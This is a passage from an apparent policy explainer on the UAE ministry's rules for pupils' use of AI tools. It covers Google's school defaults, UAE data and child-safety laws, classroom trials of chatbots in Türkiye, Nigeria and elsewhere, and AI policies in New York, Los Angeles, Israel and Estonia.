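Google's settings fit the UAE's rules less well. In primary and secondary schools, Google treats every user, including staff, as under 18 until an administrator marks them as an adult, so it may restrict a new teacher's account as if it were a child's. The ministry's cutoff is age 13, and Google has no ready-made setting for it, so the school has to put pupils in groups and turn Gemini on for the older ones.

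A Grade 7 class of 24 will have about two thirteenth birthdays a month, and after each one somebody must move the pupil from one group to the other.

The ministry's ban on entering personal data also applies to school editions, and the parents' guide separately lists seven kinds of information to keep private. Accounts themselves can be a problem because they usually carry a name. A school can reduce the risk by using codes such as "G8-014" in place of names and keeping the list of matching names offline.

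### Google's change to school accounts

On 3 November 2026 Google announced that it would turn off Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search for pupils unless their school turns them on. Chris Phillips, the company's vice president for education, wrote the announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). Schwartz reports in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026) that the change covers the school accounts of pupils from kindergarten to Grade 12. It doesn't cover pupils' personal accounts or other companies' tools.

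Google had chosen the opposite default in August, when it turned on the Gemini tab in Classroom for pupils of all ages, except in schools that had already switched Gemini in Classroom off (Google, 2026). Pupils could therefore get a chatbot without their school doing anything. Once the new default arrives, they will not have one unless the school acts, which is much safer where the law or the ministry sets an age limit.

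The new default has not reached the UAE yet. Google told AFP that it would introduce the controls worldwide, starting in the United States, but had not set a date, according to eNCA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026). McNeal's *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (2026) gives the timing as early next year. Until then, UAE schools that want Gemini off for their younger pupils have to check the setting themselves. It is unclear whether schools that have already deliberately turned Gemini on will have to do so again. Google has promised schools more details in the coming months.

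#### Why Search is on the list

School administrators can decide whether to allow Google's AI features, but they will not be able to offer pupils Search without them. Phillips told The New York Times that the two are "deeply integrated", and that pupils at a school that bans AI will see a message that Search isn't available. Google told critics that the change gives schools "more choice, not less", but McNeal argues that schools may reluctantly accept the AI because they would lose so much without Search.

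AI summaries in Google Search are a problem for primary schools in the UAE because the ministry bars children under 13 from using generative AI. Google's search results can include AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, and Google already shows these to pupils under 18 in some countries. It is unclear whether a ten-year-old who searches for "camel" and reads the summary is breaking the rule. The child only wanted a web page, but the summary comes from the same kind of model as a chatbot's answer. None of the reports on the February rules addresses this. A cautious school could keep Google Search off for these pupils and give them another search engine or a children's encyclopaedia, after checking that the replacement doesn't write AI summaries too.

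Google is also changing how Search handles homework questions. If a pupil pastes in a physics problem, Search is supposed to guide them through it step by step instead of giving the answer. Google planned to start with a pilot in selected American schools in November.

### What UAE law requires

Two federal laws apply to pupils' data, and neither sets a minimum age for using AI. That limit comes from the ministry.

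The older law is Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 on the protection of personal data, in force since 2 January 2022. It applies to organisations in the UAE that handle personal data, and to foreign ones that handle the data of people in the country. An organisation needs a lawful reason to use the data, which is often the person's consent. It must say what the data is for, collect no more than it needs and keep it secure. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it or delete it. Children have these rights too, but the law sets no separate age of consent for them.

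The law exempts government bodies that handle personal data, as well as companies in free zones that have their own data laws. It therefore normally covers private schools but probably not government schools, which have to follow the ministry's rules instead. Organisations have six months to comply after the government publishes detailed regulations, but it had still not published them more than three years after the law came into force.

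The newer law, Federal Decree-Law No. 26 of 2025 on child digital safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies have a year to comply, so the deadline is weeks away. The law applies to internet providers and to digital platforms that operate in the UAE or aim their services at people there, which should include the makers of all twelve tools. It protects everyone under 18, but its strictest data rules are for children under 13. A platform may not collect, use or share their data without a parent's explicit, verifiable consent. The parent must be able to withdraw that consent easily, and the platform may not use the data for targeted advertising.

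This law also requires parents to supervise what their children do online and to avoid opening accounts that are unsuitable for a child's age. A father who enters a false birth date so that his ten-year-old can use an image generator is breaking the maker's terms and probably this law.

The law allows exemptions for education, as lawyers at Pinsent Masons have pointed out. It would make sense for the exemptions to cover a platform made for schools. It's less clear that they would cover a general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework, since the same app also has uses unrelated to education.

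Canva leaves it to schools to obtain the necessary consent for children under 13. ConductAtlas calls this arrangement common but legally sensitive under American law. It is unclear whether a school's assurance would count as a parent's consent in the UAE. A signed form from the parents would remove most of the doubt, and schools already collect such forms for trips. Google's statement that its school edition supports compliance with American privacy laws doesn't help a school in Sharjah, which has to follow the UAE's privacy laws.

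### The examples for Grades 3 and 6

Two of the guide's examples are for children too young to use generative AI at school. One is a simple story that introduces Grade 3 to recycling, and the other is an explanation of Arabic grammar rules for Grade 6.

Both examples are consistent with the age limit if a teacher writes the prompt, but not if a child does. The teacher can ask Gemini for the story, correct it and read it aloud without the children using the tool. A Grade 6 pupil who asks Falcon why "five boys" takes a feminine number breaks the limit, because the pupil is using generative AI.

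The wording better fits the teacher as the person writing the prompts. In Ata's summary, the story is meant for Grade 3 pupils and the explanation for Grade 6 pupils, and the article doesn't describe pupils writing prompts. But Ata also introduces the examples as activities for "teachers and students" without saying which are for whom, so pupils could also be the ones writing them. Al Bayan is even less specific, presenting such uses as opportunities for pupils to develop their skills. The ministry could settle the matter by adding "for the teacher" to both examples.

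The ministry's age limit is easy to miss because Google's terms don't enforce it. Google allows Gemini in school accounts at any age, so an eight-year-old whose school has switched it on can use it without seeing the ministry's limit on screen. The school's administrator has to block Gemini for pupils below the limit.

The Grade 7 example, a summary of essential mathematical concepts, has the same problem for pupils under 13. It also appears in Claude's position on the list, and Anthropic doesn't accept minors as users. If the guide does mean Claude, the teacher has to write the prompt because no Grade 7 pupil may.

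### Three pupils and three tools

The following cases apply the ministry's rules first, then the school's permission and then the maker's terms. The pupils are invented.

#### An 11-year-old in a government school who wants Canva's image generator

Maryam is in Grade 6 and wants a picture of a wind farm for a science poster. Under the ministry's rules, she can't use an AI tool to make it because she is under 13. This applies even though the parents' guide includes Canva and gives a science poster on renewable energy as an example of its use.

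Her school can't make an exception, since none of the reports describes a power to do so. Science is also one of the subjects Grade 6 now does on paper, so her class will probably draw the wind farm.

Canva's terms are less strict than the ministry's. Maryam could use the image generator at 11 if her school had the education edition, her teacher invited and supervised her, and an administrator allowed the feature. A parent who reads only Canva's website could reasonably think Maryam may use it in class.

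If the authorised list permits government schools to use Canva, the teacher can still make the picture herself and print it. At home, Maryam may not have a personal Canva account, but a parent could generate the picture on their own account while she describes what she wants. That fits the guide's advice to try AI together.

It is not known whether she could use Canva at school to arrange text and photographs without its AI features. The ministry's age limit is for generative AI, so it shouldn't stop her, but the authorised list might.

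#### A 13-year-old in a government school who wants Suno

Saeed, a Grade 7 pupil who has just turned 13, wants to use Suno to turn his notes on the alkali metals into a song. He is old enough under the ministry's rules, and the guide suggests almost exactly this use. But Suno was not one of the four platforms the ministry approved in February, and it is unknown whether it is on the authorised list.

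If Suno is on the list, Saeed's teacher can allow him to use it under supervision. If it isn't, the teacher has to submit it to the ministry and wait, because the school can't approve it alone. This also applies if a teacher makes the song for the class on a personal account, because the restriction covers the tools anyone uses in a government school.

Suno's terms are the next unknown. Before Saeed opens an account, someone needs to check three things:

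- whether the minimum age is 13 or higher
- whether he needs a parent's consent
- whether Suno may train its models on the lyrics and recordings that he uploads

The child digital safety law's strict rules for under-13s no longer protect his data, so the answer to the last question matters more than it would have a month earlier. He should leave his name and voice out of the song.

For now, a 13-year-old pupil shouldn't use Suno at school. He may use it at home if Suno's terms allow users his age and his parents agree, because the ministry has suggested the tool to families. He could also write new words to a tune he already knows, which doesn't require an account.

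#### A 16-year-old in a Dubai private school who wants Claude

Leila is in Year 12 at a British school and wants Claude to quiz her before a history test. This looks like the easiest of the three cases. She is three years above the ministry's minimum age, the ministry approved Claude in February, and the authorised list doesn't bind her school. KHDA's guidelines on technology aren't due until 2027, so until then the school can decide for itself. Suppose it says yes.

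Anthropic's terms still bar Leila from having an account because she is a minor, and neither her parents' consent nor her school's permission changes that. The school can't get her one through Anthropic's classroom product either, because only teachers may use it. If she claims to be 18, she breaks the terms and risks losing the account and everything in it.

It is unclear why the ministry approved a chatbot that nearly all pupils are too young to use. It may have intended Claude for teachers, since Ata reported that the February tools were for both learning and teaching, but Khaleej Times listed Claude among the platforms approved for supervised use by pupils. The ministry may also have overlooked the age limit or reached an unreported agreement with Anthropic.

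Leila's teacher can use Claude to write twenty questions on the topic, check them and hand them out. Leila can type prompts herself in Gemini or Copilot if her school has turned one of them on for her year. She can have her own Claude account when she turns 18, which for most pupils happens during or just after their last year at school.

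## Whether such uses help pupils learn

The parents' guide allows AI to support a pupil's work but not to replace it. Research mostly backs that distinction. Pupils who let a chatbot do their work tend to learn less, but those who use one for support don't reliably learn more.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University reviewed the research in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (kindergarten to Grade 12), published in November. By the end of June their collection held 1,686 papers, but only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Most of the 52 are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Without random assignment, a researcher who finds that ChatGPT users get higher marks can't tell whether the chatbot helped or keener pupils were more likely to try it.

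Students were more likely to benefit when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. They often enjoyed working with AI more than working without it, even when they didn't learn more. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), Education Week's article on the review, Sarah Schwartz stresses that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

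One of the 52 studies directly concerns homework. Rismanchian and colleagues used records from an American mathematics platform to compare written problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the written problems when working without supervision. In supervised tests, their odds of getting written problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 70% right would drop to about 64%.

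The evidence for using AI as support is less direct. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those with AI knew more both right afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essay. But the students chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with.

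Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and most papers in the collection have not been peer reviewed. Walker and colleagues also found no evidence on whether gains last.

### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor in Türkiye

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of chatbot at a large high school in Türkiye. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in Grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. The school had placed pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups.

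In every session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. The groups differed only in what they could use while practising. One group had its notes and textbook. Another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version of that chatbot, with instructions to give hints rather than the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

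The table gives the control group's average scores and, for the other two groups, the scores implied by the estimated effects.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam than pupils with only books. The 17% amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error from about 1 point to 10. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

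The most likely explanation is that pupils copied the chatbot's answers. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores, but pupils did no worse on the matching exam problems than expected from the chatbot's general effect. If they had studied the faulty solutions, they would probably have repeated the errors in the exam.

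Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school that asks pupils whether a chatbot helps them could therefore get a misleading answer.

The trial took place in one fairly privileged school, where about three-quarters of the pupils had two parents with degrees and over 60% had private tutoring. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show what pupils remembered a month later. Unlike the ordinary version, the tutoring version gave hints and had the correct solutions, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences.

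Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, had expected the tutoring version to beat books alone, but "that was not the case," he told Tech & Learning. Withholding answers may not always be the better design. In a trial that Walker and colleagues include, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks. Students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The explanation may matter more than the delay, but the two trials differ in age, subject and task, so neither settles that question.

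### Lessons with Copilot in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested Microsoft's Copilot, one of the twelve tools. The pupils, usually aged about 15, were in their first year of senior secondary school at nine state schools in Benin City. In June and July 2024 they could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school.

Pupils worked in pairs at a shared computer. Each session covered a topic from the national curriculum and began with a prompt from the teacher that was designed to make Copilot act as a tutor. The pairs then asked their own questions and did exercises while the teacher walked round, kept them on task and helped with the tool. At the end, the group discussed what they had learned. The teachers had taken a three-day course that covered, among other things, the chatbot's tendency to invent facts.

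A lottery gave 657 volunteers a place and left 671 in a control group. Those given a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English. On a typical bell curve, that would take an average pupil from ahead of 50 in every 100 classmates to ahead of about 59. The pupils also gained 0.21 standard deviations on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material, so it is less likely that they had only learned to answer the researchers' questions.

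The researchers put the English gain over six weeks at 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. That comparison depends on how little pupils in Nigeria usually gain in a year, about 0.16 standard deviations on these figures, so it doesn't mean that twelve sessions with Copilot would put a pupil in Sharjah more than a year ahead.

The main weakness is that the control group had no extra sessions. Pupils with a place had up to 18 more hours of supervised English, and some of the gain may have come from the extra time. De Simone and colleagues think time alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, but they recommend testing Copilot against extra sessions with a teacher and no technology.

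In addition, 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of the control group missed the final test. If weaker pupils with a place were more likely to stay away, the gain would look too large. The effect remained positive when the researchers checked for this under cautious assumptions. But it depended more on the largest school, which had about a third of the pupils. Without that school, the gain on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

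Stronger and better-off pupils gained more, though weaker and poorer ones gained too. Some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before.

The two trials are compatible because their pupils used chatbots under different conditions. In Türkiye, pupils with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer and move on. In Nigeria, pupils had a prompt designed for tutoring, a teacher in the room and no reason to copy answers for marks. The UAE ministry's requirement that teachers supervise pupils' use therefore has some support, although the Nigerian trial had no group that used Copilot without a teacher.

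### Newer models and the trials of 2026

Both trials used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, so it would probably tutor better. But copying would also be easier, because pupils would no longer lose practice marks to the model's wrong answers. The review *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between university students' results with ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because most learning tasks didn't need the stronger model.

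The most encouraging new school trial took place in Sierra Leone, where Google and its partner Fab AI had teachers use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Among the 1,423 pupils in Grades 7 and 8, those taught with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than those who had standard lessons. Teachers used the tool during normal lessons, so extra teaching time is a less likely explanation than in Nigeria. However, Google was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

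*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, describes a much larger American trial that added an AI tutor to a mathematics practice program for 6,997 pupils in Grades 6 to 8. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they worked more slowly and answered fewer questions. They did no better overall on a later test, though they made a small gain on one kind of problem they had practised when the program required three correct answers in a row before letting them move on.

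These pupils already had a program that set and marked exercises, so the AI tutor could add less than Gemini did in Sierra Leone. Many UAE schools are probably closer to the American case.

The way a school arranges practice can matter as much as the chatbot. In a five-month programming course for 770 Taiwanese high-school pupils, everyone had the same AI tutor, but for half of them software adjusted the order of problems to their progress. Those pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in an exam taken without AI. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* cites estimates that this equals six to nine months of extra learning. Since both groups had the tutor, the trial can't show whether the tutor helped.

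### Attention, memory and creativity

The guide warns that excessive use may weaken attention, memory and creativity. Researchers call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading". This offloading can free students to explore ideas or let them skip the struggle that helps them learn, according to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026).

Memory has the most evidence. Walker and colleagues include three experiments on it:

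- Kosmyna and colleagues asked 55 university students and staff to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Afterwards, 83% of those who had used ChatGPT couldn't quote from their own essay, against 11% of the others.
- Barcaui had 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.
- Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot.

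None of these experiments shows that AI weakens memory in general. People who let ChatGPT write their sentences have less to remember, which would explain why they can't quote them. In the Brazilian experiment, the ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours preparing and the others 5.8, so studying less may account for some of the difference. To test the guide's warning, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users for months and then see how well they remember something they learned without AI.

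The English experiment is the most useful for schools because its participants were the right age, although it used GPT-3.5, an even older model than GPT-4. A simple remedy is for pupils to take notes while they use the chatbot. Pupils may need persuading, since most participants preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it helped them more.

None of the 52 studies reports a result for attention span. The ministry's own comparison of paper and devices found better concentration on paper, but it didn't isolate the effect of AI.

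Creativity isn't among the reported results either. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns that AI can hold back creativity and reasoning when students use it to avoid the effort of learning a skill. The warning carries some weight because Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Copilot. Trials have had mixed results on reasoning. German university students who researched a topic with ChatGPT gave weaker arguments than those who used Google. But Taiwanese tenth-graders who used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which guides the user with questions, did better at argument and critical thinking than classmates without it.

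Some researchers have become more hopeful, including the economist David Deming. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he writes that the few good studies available in January clearly showed that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and found "some cause for optimism". He still distinguishes between good and bad uses, so his argument challenges the view that all use is harmful but is consistent with the guide's warning about excess.

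Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects can also differ with a child's age and the skill involved. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes an AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils a little with mathematics and an AI assistant that lowered college students' grades. Results from undergraduates are therefore weak evidence of how AI will affect a Grade 8 class.

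### The guide's suggestions beside the evidence

In the table, "supported" means that trials in schools mostly point towards a benefit, "contested" means that results are mixed, and "untested" means that none of the 52 studies measured what pupils learned from that use. The verdicts apply to kinds of use because few trials tested the twelve tools themselves.

| Suggested use | Tools in the guide's examples | Verdict | Main reason |
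|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a pupil's draft | Copilot | Supported | Pupils revised more than without feedback, and did about as well as with a teacher's comments |
| Explanations and summaries | Perplexity, Falcon, Claude | Contested | Undergraduates gained, but English pupils learned less from a chatbot alone than from taking notes |
| Practice and revision | ChatGPT 5, NotebookLM | Contested | Gains in Sierra Leone, none overall in the United States, harm from the ordinary chatbot in Türkiye |
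| Materials and plans for teachers | Gemini, ChatGPT 5, Manus | Contested | Teachers saved time in England, but pupils lost motivation in Türkiye |
| Posters, pictures, songs and games | Canva, ImagineArt, Suno, Lovable | Untested | No trial of what pupils learn from them |
| Brainstorming for homework | None | Untested | The closest study asked trainee teachers how well a chatbot supported their thinking |

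The evidence on AI feedback on drafts comes from two German trials. In 2024, Meyer and colleagues found that 459 tenth-graders revised their essays more when they got AI feedback than when they got none. In 2026, with 391 pupils in Grades 10 and 11, they found no significant difference between AI and teacher feedback, either in the revised essays or in later writing. The guide's example of having Copilot review a geography essay fits these findings, though more revision doesn't prove that pupils became better writers.

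In a trial with 58 American high-school pupils, an AI-adapted textbook with quizzes and feedback led to better recall than an ordinary digital one, both immediately and several days later. The adapted textbook was similar to a NotebookLM study guide for revision, but it had so many extra features that the trial can't show which of them helped.

The evidence on teachers' own uses is mixed. In England, 259 science teachers prepared lessons with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT saved 25 minutes a week, about 31% of their preparation time, with no detected loss of quality. In Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers a chatbot to use for a term in planning, assessment and other work. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the chatbot. Exam scores didn't change on average, but fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

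The Turkish teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials, which they then taught with few changes. The trial doesn't prove that this caused the harm, but it gives good reason to take seriously the ministry's rule that teachers check AI material before class.

### Worries and hopes in the UAE

Parents in the UAE often make the same distinction as the guide. Gajitos interviewed several in August for *UAE families draw the line* (2026). Steffy Sunny, an educator with a daughter in kindergarten, said that if a child can't explain an answer in her own words, "the task may be finished but the learning has not happened". Sharina and Kenneth Garcia want their daughter in Year 2 to struggle a little and master skills herself. Glory Anana Ajani makes her seven-year-old try the work alone before she allows any use of AI, which is brief and supervised.

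Sunny's test is good because it measures what the child can do without the tool. Ajani's rule is sensible too, but little research supports it. Singh and colleagues made some American graduate students attempt a task before they could get AI help, and found no significant difference between what they and the other students learned. This may not hold for a seven-year-old. All the children in the article are well under 13, so the guide wouldn't recommend that any of them use generative AI on their own.

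*Children's reliance on chatbots 'a problem already', Dubai educators warn* (Abigael, 2026) reports a different worry, that young people will turn to AI for personal advice instead of to parents and teachers. Some educators said children were relying on systems that can't understand their emotions or recognise when they need help. In the trials, two apps designed for emotional support improved some social outcomes among university students, but those results don't show what happens when a thirteen-year-old confides in a homework chatbot.

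Dependence also affects privacy. Mina Ghali, a cybersecurity expert, told Al Bayan in October that a pupil may begin by asking for help with research and gradually add details about school, interests and personal problems. Together, these details can reveal much more than any one message. The experts in the article opposed a ban and instead wanted better critical thinking and clear limits on what pupils share.

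Midhuna Prathap, whose child is in Grade 1, told Gajitos that AI can explain a concept in several ways, and that children learning a second language can ask about it in their stronger language. That could help many pupils in the UAE, where families speak many languages. Cost is another argument for using AI in learning. The Nigerian programme cost about $48 per pupil, and one teacher could supervise about 30 pupils while each pair worked at its own level.

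There is also a practical case for using chatbots in class, since pupils can use them on their own devices anyway. A teacher can show pupils how to ask for a hint, check a claim and finish the work themselves. Whether they would do the same at home is unknown, and is probably the most important thing for a school to find out.

### Measuring the results in the UAE

El Mawkef Al Arabi noted in November that the ministry had announced no details of how it would evaluate the tools' effect on learning. The ministry's evaluation of the AI curriculum covered lessons about AI, not the use of AI in other subjects.

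The ministry could study the tools much as it compared digital and paper classes. It could randomly assign some Grade 9 classes to revise with a chatbot and the rest to do the same amount of revision without one, then test all the pupils on paper a month later. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 pupils in each group, and more when whole classes are assigned together. Government schools have more than enough pupils for such a trial.

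## What other school systems have decided

Several school systems abroad have chosen differently from the UAE ministry. New York and Los Angeles have stopped most or all of their pupils from using generative AI at school. Israel has a catalogue of approved tools with rules for each grade, and Estonia has made a national agreement with AI companies. Scotland and Northern Ireland give schools guidance and leave more decisions to them.

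### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the day the UAE Cabinet approved an AI curriculum for all schools, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York and Los Angeles, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York a month later, but by the next summer New York had reversed its decision and Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The new bans are much broader because they cover a whole type of software instead of one chatbot.

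New York's ban runs for the 2026-27 school year and covers pupils from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, to Grade 8. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The city makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities who need assistive technology, for multilingual learners and for career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The city bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

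High schools may run five pilots, supervised by a trained teacher, for at most 50,000 pupils in total, or roughly one in six of the city's high-school pupils.

| Pilot tool | What pupils do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Solve mathematics problems with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher chose | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
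| Playlab | Use apps made for one assignment and check the output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a local problem | One lesson a week |

None of these is among the UAE's twelve tools. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said none is a chatbot and that the city was not bringing ChatGPT or Claude into its curricula. All high-school pupils, including those outside the pilots, also have two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

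The New York City Mayor's Office gives the reasons in *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use but a sixteen-year-old can learn to handle. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels argued that children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again, and that a chatbot removes this struggle.

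Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The Sierra Leone trial of Gemini isn't a counterexample, since Google helped run it. But good results for younger children are lacking partly because little research has been done on them, which is a reason both to be cautious and to run trials.

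Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for pupils in every grade. The ban affects about 378,000 pupils (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The district's earlier policy was much like the UAE's. Pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools once they had taken a course on digital citizenship and read the district's rules (K-12 Dive, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The district told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while it reviewed how schools use AI in teaching and what safeguards they need.

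*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators introduced the ban on their own authority, in the spirit of the elected school board's June vote to limit screen time. Board members were surprised to learn of it at a committee meeting, where parents had come to demand a ban. No board member quoted in the article objected to the ban itself, but Nick Melvoin was uneasy that the board had not authorised it and said the district should publicise it.

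#### Whether a ban can work

Los Angeles uses filtering software called Lightspeed, which blocks any website or app it classifies as an AI tool. The block also works on a pupil's own laptop, but only while the pupil is signed in to a school account. A pupil who signs out can still have ChatGPT write an essay at home, and the district has no policy on that yet.

Generative AI is harder to block when it is built into other software, such as Canva, some translation apps and Google Search. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that it may be impossible to switch it off for a whole school. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with Google's AI summaries, but this is a weak solution because pupils will usually have already read them.

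New York's policy is to switch off the AI in more than 38 programs that schools already used, and to remove any program whose AI can't be switched off. This is stricter and easier to check, but someone has to review every product. Eight days before term, it was still unclear which tools the ban would affect, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein it was "a lazy argument" to say that AI is everywhere, so schools shouldn't try to restrict it. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University hopes the bans will give people time to work out what would make a product safe for schools, though she would prefer schools or communities, rather than a huge district, to set the rules.

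Clancy's argument is somewhat persuasive for New York and Los Angeles, which are large enough for companies to care about losing them. But companies can also put pressure on school systems. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Los Angeles is reviewing Google's plan to offer Search only with its AI features. If Google goes ahead and the ban stays, Los Angeles pupils will need another search engine.

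Both bans may be temporary. New York has set up a group of pupils, teachers, parents and experts to study the ban and the pilots and publish recommendations. In Los Angeles, a board committee meets next on 9 December and should make its recommendations by the end of the school year. The district also plans to survey parents, pupils and staff (Yu, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*, 2026).

### Israel's catalogue of tools

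Israel's education ministry allows schools to use only the AI tools in its online catalogue, and what a pupil may do with them depends on the grade. The ministry's summary of its guidelines, *תקציר להנחיות שימוש בכלי בינה מלאכותית במערכת החינוך* (2025), sets out four stages:

- In Grades 1 to 3, pupils don't use generative AI, though teachers may discuss it with them.
- In Grade 4, they may use only a chatbot that the ministry made for schools.
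- In Grades 5 to 7, they may also use the approved tools in the catalogue, under a teacher's guidance and supervision.
- From Grade 8, they may use approved tools on their own.

The summary dates from January 2025, and the ministry said it would keep updating the rules, so the stages may have changed since.

Israeli children can start using AI at about nine, four years earlier than in the UAE. Israel's education ministry developed two chatbots so that pupils could try AI in an educational setting. This avoids one of the UAE's problems, because the ministry sets the minimum age for its own chatbots and no company can change it.

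A grade limit is also simpler than the UAE's age limit, which splits Grade 7 classes. A Grade 7 teacher in Israel can use an approved tool with the whole class, except pupils whose parents have refused.

In Israel, schools need parents' consent for pupils to use AI from Grade 4 on, and must offer another activity to children without consent. Pupils must acknowledge AI in any work they make with it, and Israel's education ministry recommends using invented names and imaginary situations in prompts.

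### Estonia's national agreement

Estonia negotiated with AI companies before giving pupils access to their tools. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with the government to provide ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, to upper-secondary schools. A foundation set up by the state and private partners runs the programme, called AI Leap. It is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s.

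AI Leap started in September 2025 with Grades 10 and 11, when most pupils are 16 or 17. The organisers planned to reach 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers in the first year, and to add vocational schools and the next Grade 10 in 2026. They wanted all pupils to have the same access to the tools, whatever their families could afford, and teachers to learn to use the tools alongside their pupils.

A government that negotiates a national agreement for every pupil can ask for school accounts, limits on the use of data and an age limit that fits its own rules. The UAE's list leaves these negotiations to each school, and a single private school in Ajman has little chance of getting OpenAI to change its terms. The disadvantage of a national agreement is that the whole country then depends on a few companies, and switching becomes harder once thousands of teachers have built lessons around one product.

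AI Leap's effect on learning is still unconfirmed. It will also be difficult to measure, because the programme was meant for all pupils in the two grades. If nearly every school joins at once, researchers will have no similar group without the tools to compare against. Estonia could have avoided this by drawing lots to decide which schools started a year later.

### Guidance in Scotland and Northern Ireland

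Scotland relies mainly on teachers' judgement. The country's largest teaching union, the Educational Institute of Scotland (EIS), and the government agreed in 2025 to develop guidelines together. In its foreword to the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, the EIS says it agreed because it regards education as a human activity built on relationships, and teachers as trained professionals who should help decide which technology schools buy and how they use it.

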